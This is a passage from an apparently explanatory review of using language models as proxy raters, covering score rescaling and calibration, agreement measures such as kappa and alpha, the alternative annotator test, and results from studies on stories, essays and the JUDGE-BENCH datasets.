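Researchers could avoid the problem by using ratings from before ChatGPT, but *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* points out that popular public datasets may have been part of the models' training data. A model might then match the human scores partly because it has already seen them.

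### Four ways to put scores on one scale

Once the human ratings are in order, the simplest conversion is linear rescaling, which only changes the units. To turn a score *x* from 0 to 100 into a score *y* from 1 to 7, the formula is

*y* = 1 + 6*x* / 100

so 0 becomes 1, 50 becomes 4 and 100 becomes 7. The general rule is to subtract the old minimum, multiply by the new range divided by the old range, and add the new minimum. Forgetting the minimum is an easy mistake. Someone who converts a scale from 1 to 5 into one from 1 to 7 by multiplying by 7/5 turns the lowest score into 1.4. Rescaling leaves a rater's habits untouched, so a model that is too generous on the old scale will be too generous on the new one.

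People also use the same scale differently. Suppose raters A and B score five texts from 1 to 5. A gives 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3, and B gives 3, 4, 2, 3 and 1. They never give a text the same score, and A's scores are 1.8 points higher on average, but they largely agree about which texts are better.

Standardising brings this out by measuring each score against the rater's own average:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / SD

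SD is the standard deviation of that rater's scores. A's mean is 4.4 and B's is 2.6. Their standard deviations are 0.80 and 1.02, calculated by dividing by the number of texts. A's score of 5 for the first text therefore becomes (5 − 4.4) / 0.80 = 0.75, and B's score of 3 becomes (3 − 2.6) / 1.02 = 0.39. The table also shows the scores converted to ranks and bins.

| Text | A | B | A's *z* | B's *z* | A's rank | B's rank | A's bin | B's bin |
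|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 4 | 3.5 | high | medium |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 4 | 5 | high | high |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | −0.50 | −0.59 | 2 | 2 | high | low |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 4 | 3.5 | high | medium |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | −1.75 | −1.57 | 1 | 1 | medium | low |

The two sets of z-scores are close, differing by about a third of a standard deviation on average. Multiplying A's and B's z-scores for each text and averaging the five products gives their correlation, 0.93.

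Standardising removes differences in raters' average scores and in how widely they spread their scores. That is useful if B is just a strict person. If B is the human reference and A is a model, standardising conceals the model's main fault, which is that it rates everything too high. This fault matters whenever someone acts on the scores. If these were toxicity ratings and a website hid every comment rated 4 or more, it would hide four of the five comments using A's scores and one using B's.

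Z-scores are unreliable when raters have seen different items. Suppose one person rates five good explanations 6, 6, 7, 5 and 6, and another rates five bad ones 2, 2, 3, 1 and 2. Both sets of z-scores are 0, 0, 1.58, −1.58 and 0. The best bad explanation gets the same score as the best good one, because the formula removes the difference in quality as if it were a difference in strictness. This risk is common because crowd workers rarely rate every item. Assigning items at random reduces it, provided that everyone rates enough of them. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that estimates each rater's strictness and each item's quality together, which works if the raters' items overlap. A rater who gives every item the same score can't be standardised, because the standard deviation is zero.

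Converting to ranks goes further and keeps only the order of the items. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest score and tied texts share the average of their ranks, so A's three 5s each get a rank of 4. Stretching one end of the scale doesn't change a rater's ranks, but ranks make a small difference in quality look the same as a large one.

Binning sorts the scores into a few groups. In the table, 1 and 2 are low, 3 is medium, and 4 and 5 are high. This removes small differences, such as whether a good text deserves a 4 or a 5. It doesn't correct for differences in strictness, and A and B end up in the same bin only for the second text. The boundaries are also arbitrary. Scores of 3 and 4 fall into different bins while 4 and 5 fall into the same one, so moving a boundary can change how well two raters seem to agree.

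### Learning the conversion from human ratings

None of these four operations uses human scores to correct the model's. Calibration does. Suppose now that B is a model and A's scores are the human reference. The straight line that best fits the five pairs is

predicted human score = 2.5 + 0.73 × model score

This adjustment changes the model's 3 to 4.7 and its 1 to 3.2, and reduces the mean absolute error from 1.8 points to 0.26. Unlike standardising, it produces scores on the human scale and keeps the size of the model's original bias visible.

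The error of 0.26 is too low, however, because the line was fitted to the same five texts it is judged on. If the second text is left out, A's score is always exactly two points above B's, so a line fits the other four texts perfectly. For the omitted text, that line predicts 4 + 2 = 6, but the human score was 5, the top of the scale. Leaving out each text in turn gives a mean absolute error of 0.52, twice the original figure. Any mapping partly fits chance patterns in the items used to create it, so only by testing it on new items can we tell how much of the improvement will last. The same problem arises when a model's scores are standardised and then given the mean and spread of the human scores in the test. The model's bias will be zero whatever its quality, because the conversion used those human scores to set its mean.

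#### A lookup table from model scores to human scores

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, tested a mapping that treats each score as a separate category. They represent a score as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of that score, then use a form of linear regression to predict the human row from the model's row. With this set-up, and the very small penalty they use to keep the calculation stable, the regression comes down to counting. If the model gave a 5 to 40 of the training items, and people rated 20 of those 4, 12 of them 5 and 8 of them 3, every later 5 from the model becomes a 4. The result is a lookup table that replaces each model score with the human score that most often went with it.

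The team tried this with Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 tasks, from rating the coherence of summaries to judging how risky a medical question is. For each task, they used 100 human-rated items to build the table and 300 others to test it. In smaller datasets, they used a quarter of the items to build the table and the rest to test it. They repeated this with ten random splits. On one task, one or two items per category were enough for a large improvement.

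The reported average gain of 142% is an average of relative gains in accuracy, not a rise of 142 percentage points. Accuracy here is the share of items on which the model and a human gave exactly the same answer. For example, Claude's accuracy on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 79.7%, which counted as a gain of about 1,670%.

Claude's median gain was only about 7%. Its average gain was 117%, but two such tasks account for most of that, and without them the average would be 14%. Its accuracy improved on 23 of the 29 tasks, stayed the same on two and fell on four. A typical user can therefore expect a modest improvement, with a small chance of a very large one.

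Even the large gains may have little to do with judging texts. On fluency, all three models went from under 5% accuracy to about 80%, as we would expect if people gave most summaries the same score and the table changed nearly every model score to that one. A rater that always gave that score without reading the summaries could have done about as well. In the other extreme case, the models labelled answers to medical questions "non-serious" where a nurse had chosen "not medical". Translating one label into the other corrected a real misunderstanding, but the table cannot separate two texts that the model scored the same. Researchers who report accuracy after calibration should also report the accuracy of always choosing the most common human score.

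A table learned on one task can work on a similar one. The team took the coherence table from one set of reasoning problems and applied it to three others. On one of these, Claude's accuracy was 72.7% without a table, 76.6% with the transferred table and 77.6% with one learned on that set. This suggests that a model's rating tendencies on a given criterion are fairly stable, at least when the scale and the kind of text stay the same. By contrast, adding one rated example per category to the prompt barely changed average accuracy.

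#### A statistical model of both raters

A lookup table ignores the order of the scores, so it treats mistaking a 5 for a 4 as no better than mistaking it for a 1. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use the order. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each text has a hidden quality *Z* in the eyes of people, and that a series of cutoffs divides *Z* into scores. The probability that a person gives a score of at most *k* is

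P(score ≤ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*Z* − *c*ₖ))

where *c*ₖ is the cutoff above score *k*. If *Z* equals the cutoff, half of people would give a higher score. If *Z* is two units above it, 88% would.

The method assumes that the language model's hidden score equals *β* × *Z* + *γ* × *X*. *β* describes how strongly the model responds to what people value, and *X* stands for features such as length that may affect the model and people differently. To fit the equation, the researchers obtain the model's probability for each possible score, convert these probabilities into a single number per text, and find the cutoffs and other values that best predict the human ratings. The output is a probability for each human score. Together, these probabilities can serve as an estimate of a soft label, which the language model's own probabilities don't reliably provide.

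Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 2,780 rated responses from the BigGen Bench benchmark and 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers. They fitted Bridge to between 20 and 320 human labels and left out the features *X*, which are hard to estimate from so few labels. Averaged over the six models, Bridge predicted human ratings more accurately than the raw scores, and its probabilities were closer to how often people gave each score. Ordinary logistic regression on each model's probabilities also beat the raw scores, but Bridge did at least as well as the regression, and clearly better on BigGen Bench.

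BigGen Bench has four responses to each prompt, and all four were kept together in either the fitting data or the test data. Dividing them would have meant testing the mapping on prompts already used to fit it, and the result would have been weaker evidence of how well the mapping works on new prompts.

With more data, researchers can use the features to identify where people's and models' ratings differ. Compared with people, all six models gave lower scores to longer responses on both datasets, and in Chatbot Arena they undervalued creative and engaging answers. These associations may not be causal, and they depend on the statistical model being roughly right. If people's ratings depend on something the researchers left out, part of its effect may be attributed to length or creativity.

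#### Using what raters wrote

Both of these methods adjust the model's scores to fit people's. Researchers can also adjust the human scores. Two people may notice the same flaw in an answer but choose different labels because one calls it minor and the other major. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) had eight selected Mechanical Turk workers judge the completeness of answers to questions about news articles, with five workers for each answer. The workers chose one of four labels (complete, missing minor information, missing major information, missing everything) and explained their choice. GPT-4 then used the label, the explanation and a marking scheme to turn each judgement into a score from 0 to 100. For example, the scheme took off between 5 and 30 points for missing minor details.

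To check the results, three experts applied the same marking scheme to 145 of the judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points. Scores from a fixed conversion of the four labels into 100, 70, 30 and 0 differed by 10.1 points. Without the marking scheme, GPT-4's scores differed by 12.9 points, more than the fixed conversion's.

Most of the improvement came from better spacing of the labels rather than from the individual explanations. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each of GPT-4's scores with its average for that label, the error was still only 8.4. Those averages were 78.6 for answers missing minor information and 50.9 for answers missing major information, compared with 70 and 30 in the fixed conversion. Averaging such labels as evenly spaced numbers therefore assumes a spacing that may not match the workers' own explanations.

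The explanations helped to distinguish between answers with the same label, though only about as consistently as the experts could. They did not increase agreement between workers, as the average rank correlation between two workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. This fits Wadhwa and colleagues' aim of preserving real differences of opinion. The method is riskier when the human scores will serve as the reference for a proxy rater. GPT-4 helped produce those scores, so a similar model may agree with them partly because it applies the marking scheme in the same way.

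## How is agreement measured, and how much is enough?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the model and the human raters give the same answer. If both judge whether 100 comments are acceptable and give the same answer on 80 of them, agreement is 80%.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| People reject | 8 | 2 | 10 |
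| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The model and people agree on 87 + 2 = 89 of the 100 comments, so percent agreement is 89%. But the model rejected only two of the ten comments that people rejected. A program that accepted every comment would agree with people 90% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if the people and the model each accepted as many comments as they actually did, but chose them at random. Both would then accept 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the comments and both would reject 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so *p*ₑ is 86%. Kappa is (0.89 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.21, so the model achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement over chance. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of zero.

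Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If people and the model had each accepted about half of the comments, 89% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. When one answer is rare, a few items can change kappa a lot. Two of the model's five rejections matched people's, which gave a kappa of 0.21. If four had matched, kappa would be 0.50.

In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), eleven language models and two simple text-matching programs acted as judges, marking the answers that nine models (some of them also judges) gave to 400 trivia questions. Even judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers sometimes gave a model a total score more than 10 percentage points away from the human one. Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but estimates chance agreement from both raters' pooled answers, was a better indicator of how close the total scores were.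 When it was above 0.8, they were within about 5 points. People almost always agreed on these factual questions, so the gaps came from the judges and not from differences of opinion.

### One set of scores, eight results

Scales with more than two points need other measures, and the same model can look excellent by one measure and useless by another. In the previous section, rater A scored five texts 5, 5, 4, 5, 3, and rater B scored them 3, 4, 2, 3, 1. Here, A is the human reference and B is the model.

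| Measure | Result | Question it answers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | How often are the scores identical? | Near misses, and matches due to chance |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.14 | How often are they identical, beyond chance? | Near misses |
| Weighted kappa | 0.31 | How close are they, beyond chance? | Whether the errors are consistent or random |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.07 | How closely does a group of raters agree, beyond chance? | Which rater causes the disagreement |
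| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | Do the scores rise and fall together along a straight line? | Harshness, and how widely each rater spreads the scores |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.92 | Do the raters put the texts in the same order? | Harshness, and the size of the gaps between texts |
| Bias | −1.8 | Is the model too high or too low on average? | Errors that cancel out |
| Mean absolute error | 1.8 | How far off is the average score? | The direction of the errors, and whether the model can tell texts apart |

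Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With squared weights, as in the table, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The average squared difference between A and B is 3.4. If we paired their scores at random, it would be 4.92, so weighted kappa is 1 − 3.4 / 4.92 = 0.31. With weights proportional to the size of the disagreement, weighted kappa would be 0.04. A weighted kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report the weights.

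The version of Krippendorff's alpha for numerical scores compares the same 3.4 with the average squared difference between any two of the ten scores, 3.67. Pooling the scores this way counts B's harshness fully as disagreement, so alpha is lower than weighted kappa. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so researchers often use it to describe how well a group of crowd workers agree. It is less suited to comparing one model with that group.

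The correlations are high because B's harshness does not affect them. Mean absolute error can be low even when a model cannot tell one text from another. A model that scored every text 4.4 would have an error of only 0.72, less than half of B's. Reporting the correlation, bias and mean absolute error together exposes both problems.

### Is it 80% or 60%?

Researchers still cite the 2023 version of GPT-4's agreement with people, though few people would now choose that model as a rater. The figure depends heavily on which votes are counted. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of chatbot answers to open-ended questions and choose a winner or declare a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, and the team counted a change of verdict as a tie. The results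 for the first question in each conversation were as follows.

| | Ties and inconsistent votes kept | Ties and inconsistent votes dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

When GPT-4 scored each answer separately instead of comparing the two, its agreement with people was 60% with ties kept and 85% without them.

The headline figure of over 80% comes from the right-hand column. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) points out that agreement falls to about 60% when ties and inconsistent votes are included. The paper calls this slightly better than random guessing, which is too harsh, because guessing among three options would give 33%. Kappa, which corrects for chance, is 0.70 for 85% agreement without ties (where chance is 50%) and 0.49 for 66% agreement with ties (where chance is 33%). The model did much better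 than chance in both cases, but less so when ties were included.

Dropping ties removed 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. The remaining pairs, on which both had a clear preference, are probably the easier ones. Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. Even without ties, it rose from about 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Any competent judge will therefore show high agreement on a benchmark with many unequal pairs.

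Wu and Aji used harder pairs in their own experiment. They took 40 questions and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each, some of them shorter or with deliberate errors in facts, spelling or grammar. With all votes included, GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with crowd workers and 0.09 with experts. But the experts and crowd workers had a kappa of only 0.08 with each other, so these figures are weak evidence against the model. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, had a kappa of 0.51 with each other. Two models can agree because they share a preference, such as for longer answers, so their agreement does not show that either is right.

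### Agreement on items and on rankings

Researchers often use a proxy rater to find out which of several systems is best. A model can do this well while being unreliable on single items. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the small model Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of just 0.66 with people, but its ranking of the nine systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response did about as well, with a pi of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.99.

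Random errors on single answers largely cancel out over 400 questions, and a judge that is equally strict with every system leaves their order unchanged. The ranking can still be wrong if the judge favours one system, for instance by giving long answers higher scores when that system is wordy. The ranking was also fairly easy, since the systems ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, though most judges had trouble telling the weaker systems apart.

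Ranking only a few systems provides very little evidence of agreement. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what people meant in interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 interpretations, and trained people scored 60 of them, 12 from each model. The model rankings from the two sets of scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60, with a *p*-value of 0.28.

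Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, and 21 of those match the human order at least as well as Claude's ranking does, so a random ranking would do as well about one time in six. With five models, an exact two-sided test is significant at the usual 5% level only if the two orders are identical or completely reversed. Five models are therefore too few to tell whether Claude's ranking was poor.

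Han and colleagues recommend using a model to eliminate weak candidates, because people and Claude placed the same two of the five models at the bottom, which would happen by chance one time in ten. The averages also differed by 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Of Claude's measures, coherence correlated most strongly with the overall human ranking (0.67), yet Claude gave 59 of the 60 human-rated interpretations the top score for coherence. The coherence scores therefore barely distinguished single interpretations, and the ranking of the five models by coherence was based on averages that were nearly identical for four of them.

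### The human benchmark

No value of kappa or correlation is enough for every purpose. Conventional labels such as "fair" and "moderate" don't depend on what the scores are for or how much people disagree about the criterion. Researchers therefore often use agreement between people as the benchmark. If two people's ratings of jokes correlate at only 0.3, it would be unreasonable to demand 0.9 from a model.

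This comparison is fair only if agreement is measured the same way for the model and for people. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) studied how expectations affect people's opinions of chatbots, and used GPT-5 to score what participants had made with them. To check GPT-5, three people rated 54 submissions for each task. GPT-5's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.301 with the mean of the three people's scores, while the people's scores had an average correlation of 0.298 with one another. The paper concluded that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed among themselves.

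But GPT-5 had the easier target. One person's score reflects personal taste and lapses of attention as well as the quality of the submission. Much of this cancels out in a mean, so a rater who picks up on what people have in common will correlate better with the mean than with any one person. If every pair of people has a correlation of *r*, another person like them would have a correlation with the mean of *k* people of about

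*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

The middle column below applies this formula to Morabito and colleagues' figures. Its values are only estimates, because the formula assumes that all raters agree equally well and strictly applies only to Pearson correlations, while Morabito and colleagues report rank correlations.

| Task | Two people | A fourth person and the mean of three (estimate) | GPT-5 and the mean of three |
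|---|---|---|---|
| Image matching a target | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Job application message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Funny acronym | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

When compared on equal terms, GPT-5 still does well on the images, where there was a target to compare with. On the two more subjective tasks, where a human benchmark matters most, its correlation is only about half what we would expect from another person.

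The MT-Bench result changes in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their first measure can underestimate agreement between people relative to agreement between the model and people. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a model that votes A agrees with two of the three people. When the team instead compared GPT-4 and each person with the human majority, leaving out ties, GPT-4 went from leading to trailing, agreeing with the majority 85% of the time against 90% for individual people. This second comparison favours people, however, because each person's own vote helped to form the majority.

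### The alternative annotator test

A fairer method is to leave a person out of the group and see whether that person or the model is closer to everyone else. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns this idea into a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. Have at least three people rate between 50 and 100 items, with several ratings for each item.
2. Leave one person out. For each item, measure how well that person's rating matches the others' ratings, then do the same for the model's. With categories, the measure is the share of the others who gave the same answer. With numerical scores, it is the root mean squared error, a typical distance from the others' scores that gives extra weight to large misses.
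3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Allow for the cost saving by subtracting a margin, ε, from the person's share. The paper uses 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, who cost more to hire. A paired *t*-test then checks whether the model's share is significantly larger than the person's reduced share. If it is, the model beats that person.
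5. Repeat this with each person left out in turn. Correct for the number of tests, so that false wins make up no more than 5% of all wins on average.
6. Calculate the win rate, which is the share of people whom the model beats. The model passes if its win rate is at least 0.5.

The camera explanation, which people rated 6, 6, 5, 4 and 6 and the model rated 5, shows how step 2 works. If we leave out one of the people who gave a 6, the remaining scores are 6, 5, 4 and 6. The model's root mean squared error against these scores is 0.87 and the left-out person's is 1.12, so the model does better. It does at least as well as the left-out person whichever of the five we leave out. But if we treat the scores as categories, the model matches only one of those four people, while the person who gave a 6 matches two.

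Measuring agreement by distance from the human raters' scores favours scores near the middle of the group. The paper proves that the ideal rater under this measure always gives the mean, or the majority vote when the ratings are categories. The standard test is therefore wrong for a model meant to reproduce the spread of opinion.

The margin also lets a model pass even if it is worse than the people it replaces. Suppose an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, and the model does at least as well as the expert on 70%. With a margin of 0.2, the model needs to exceed only 65%, so it can win if there are enough items. Accepting a worse model to cut costs may be sensible for a large, low-stakes job, but passing the test doesn't show that the model is as accurate as the experts.

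#### Results on ten datasets

The paper applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Two of them could not process images, so the last two tasks used only the other four. These results are for prompts without rated examples.

| Dataset | Task | Human raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
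| LGBTeen | Assess chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled raters | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled raters | 2 of 6 |
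| CEBaB-S | Give the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled raters | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

On eight of the ten datasets, at least one model passed. With four rated examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval. The best model varied by task. On Lesion, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six people and GPT-4o beat none. On 10k Prompts, GPT-4o-mini beat 92% of the people and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat 8%.

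None of the models passed on MT-Bench, the source of the famous 80% figure, but they may not have been worse than people. The test puts the burden of proof on the model, so a model can fail because there are too few ratings or because people disagree too much. Each item there had only about two human ratings, so a single person often had to represent "the others". Across the datasets, the models that passed usually needed fewer than 100 items with a margin of 0.2, and between 100 and 150 with a margin of 0.1.

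#### One pass mark for several criteria

A single result for a whole dataset can hide large differences between criteria. GPT-4o passed overall on LGBTeen, which covers ten aspects of emotional support, with a win rate of 0.75. But sensitivity was the only aspect on which all six models passed. Only one or two models passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. The models tended to fail where a rater needed more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of context. Someone who saw only the overall result might use GPT-4o for aspects on which it had failed.

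A model can fail on a dataset as a whole but pass on some of its criteria. Without rated examples, no model passed on SummEval as a whole, although most passed on coherence and relevance. They failed on fluency and on consistency with the source text. On Lesion, all the models passed on features related to colour but struggled with shape. A researcher who needs several criteria should therefore test the model on each one separately, which requires enough ratings for each.

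### When more than one rating is acceptable

Leaving one person out makes the comparison fairer, but it still treats each person's rating as the only answer that person would accept. Zheng and colleagues found signs that this is often untrue. When someone disagreed with GPT-4 about a pair of answers, the team showed them GPT-4's explanation. People considered GPT-4's verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

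Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if items can have more than one correct rating. They distinguish forced-choice ratings, where the rater must pick one answer, from response-set ratings, where the rater selects every answer that seems reasonable.

Suppose 100 people read a comment. Thirty think only "toxic" is a reasonable label, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 would accept either. Under forced choice, those 40 have to pick one. If 30 of them pick "not toxic", that label wins the majority vote 60 to 40, even though 70 of the 100 people consider "toxic" reasonable. A website that hides comments when at least half of readers consider "toxic" a reasonable label should hide this one.

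People may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment but usually choose "not toxic" when they must pick one. If a model also rates both labels as reasonable but usually picks "toxic", forced-choice agreement would count those picks as errors. The usual validation would rank that model below one that matches people's forced choices but differs from them on which labels are reasonable.

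Guerdan and colleagues tested this with five commercial models and Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, the model selected by the usual methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one selected by their own approach. This is the largest gap they report, and it comes from one criterion, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be in a typical study.

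Researchers collecting new ratings can let people select every answer they consider reasonable, or add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Existing datasets are harder to fix because they usually contain only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues' framework can estimate the sets of answers raters would have considered reasonable, but it requires assumptions about how often raters make mistakes and how they choose when two answers seem reasonable. It also assumes that these tendencies are the same for every rater on a given item.

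## How closely have models matched human ratings?

How closely the models of 2023 matched human ratings depended heavily on whether researchers compared single texts or averages over many texts. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three smaller models rate 1,056 short stories, most by older systems such as GPT-2. Three people had already rated each story from 1 to 5 on six criteria: relevance to its prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. The best model was Beluga-13B, a version of Llama 2 that Stability AI had trained further.

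Averaged over the six criteria, Beluga's scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.70 with people's average scores, compared with 0.73 for individual people's scores. Chhun and colleagues calculated both figures for whole systems, by averaging the scores that each system's stories received and comparing the resulting rankings. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.70 means that the model and people agreed on the better system in 85% of pairs. For single stories, Beluga's correlation was only 0.25 and GPT-3.5's was 0.18. Both models agreed with people on the better story in roughly 60% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

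The figure of 0.73 for people is inflated because the average includes each person's own scores. The comparison is also imprecise because there were only about ten systems to rank. Statistical tests could not clearly separate Beluga from BARTScore, an older automatic metric with a correlation of 0.57. The human scores for single stories were noisy, too. The reliability of the three people's average (intraclass correlation) ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, which limits how well any rater could match it.

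Chhun and colleagues concluded that models are unreliable for evaluating a single story but can help compare systems. They then had Beluga rate 384 new stories by Llama-based models, and it gave them average scores of 3.8 to 4.1, compared with 3.4 for human-written stories. No people rated the new stories. The conclusion that these models write at least as well as people therefore assumes that Beluga, which was tested mostly on much weaker stories, remains accurate on better ones.

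### Essays

In one study of essay marking, human graders agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with them. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B grade 1,783 essays by 8th-grade students about whether computers benefit society. The models received the human graders' marking instructions but no rated examples. Two people had graded each essay from 1 to 6.

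| | Other human grader | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation with a human grader | 0.72 | 0.58–0.59 | 0.21–0.23 |
| The same, with essay length held constant (estimate) | 0.37 | 0.17–0.20 | 0.09–0.12 |
| Average score | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |

Llama 2 matched the human grades much better than GPT-3.5 did, but much of its lead comes from essay length. The human grades correlated with essay length at about 0.75, so a program that only counted words would have matched a human grader about as well as the other grader did, and better than either model. Llama 2's scores also rose with length (0.66), while GPT-3.5's hardly did (0.20). The middle row of the table shows the correlations with length held constant, calculated from Kundu and Barbosa's figures using the standard formula for partial correlation. On this measure, Llama 2's lead over GPT-3.5 is small, and both are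 well behind the second human grader. The graders may not have been rewarding length itself, since better writers can write more in the time allowed.

Both models did worse on 1,569 narratives about patience by 7th-grade students, which people had scored from 0 to 15. Llama 2's correlations with the two human graders were 0.38 and 0.40, and GPT-3.5's were 0.18 and 0.19. People gave an average of 8 points, and both models averaged fewer than 3.

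Kundu and Barbosa also tested Llama 3. Its correlation with human ratings was 16% lower than Llama 2's on the first task and 29.5% higher on the second, which works out to about 0.5 on both. This test did not include GPT-4, but in Murugadoss and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 matched human ratings more closely than Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 did.

### Twenty datasets at once

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested how much the match between models and human raters varies from one task to another. They combined 20 datasets, with over 70,000 human-rated items, into a benchmark called JUDGE-BENCH. They ran 11 models on it, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and open models such as Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, and gave them the human raters' original instructions where available. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa for categorical ratings and Spearman's correlation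 for ratings on a scale.

Six of the models gave a usable answer at least 98% of the time. Among these, GPT-4o had the highest average correlation, at 0.50, and tied with Llama 3.1 70B for the highest average kappa, at 0.28. GPT-4o's kappa varied widely across datasets, from −0.24 to 0.84. The table shows GPT-4o's results on most of the datasets that have a human benchmark.

| What people judged | Raters | Items | Measure | GPT-4o | Human benchmark |
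|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary fits the facts in its article | Non-experts | 953 | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whether a step-by-step logical argument is sound | Experts | 300 | Kappa | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Whether a chatbot's reply is safe | Crowd workers | 990 | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Whether a reply fits a written dialogue | Non-experts | 100 | Spearman | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Whether a reply fits a telephone conversation | Non-experts | 100 | Spearman | 0.66 | 0.80 |
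| Quality of English–German translations | Professional translators | 14,122 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Quality of Chinese–English translations | Professional translators | 19,974 | Spearman | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Four qualities of news summaries | Non-experts | 420 | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Four qualities of replies in chats about a topic | Experts | 60 | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.56 |

The human benchmark is the agreement between one person's ratings and everyone's combined ratings, including that person's. This makes it too high when there are few raters. If three people rated at random, each person's scores would still correlate at about 0.58 with the average, because they make up a third of it. The benchmarks for the chats, the news summaries and the Chinese–English translations are close to 0.58, and Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.1 for all three. A fourth person might have matched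 the chat ratings no better than GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o's 0.59 on the news summaries is better than it looks.

GPT-4o clearly beat the human benchmark on one dataset, in which people scored 52 machine-written recipes on six qualities, such as grammar and verbosity. Its average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for people.

#### Safety ratings

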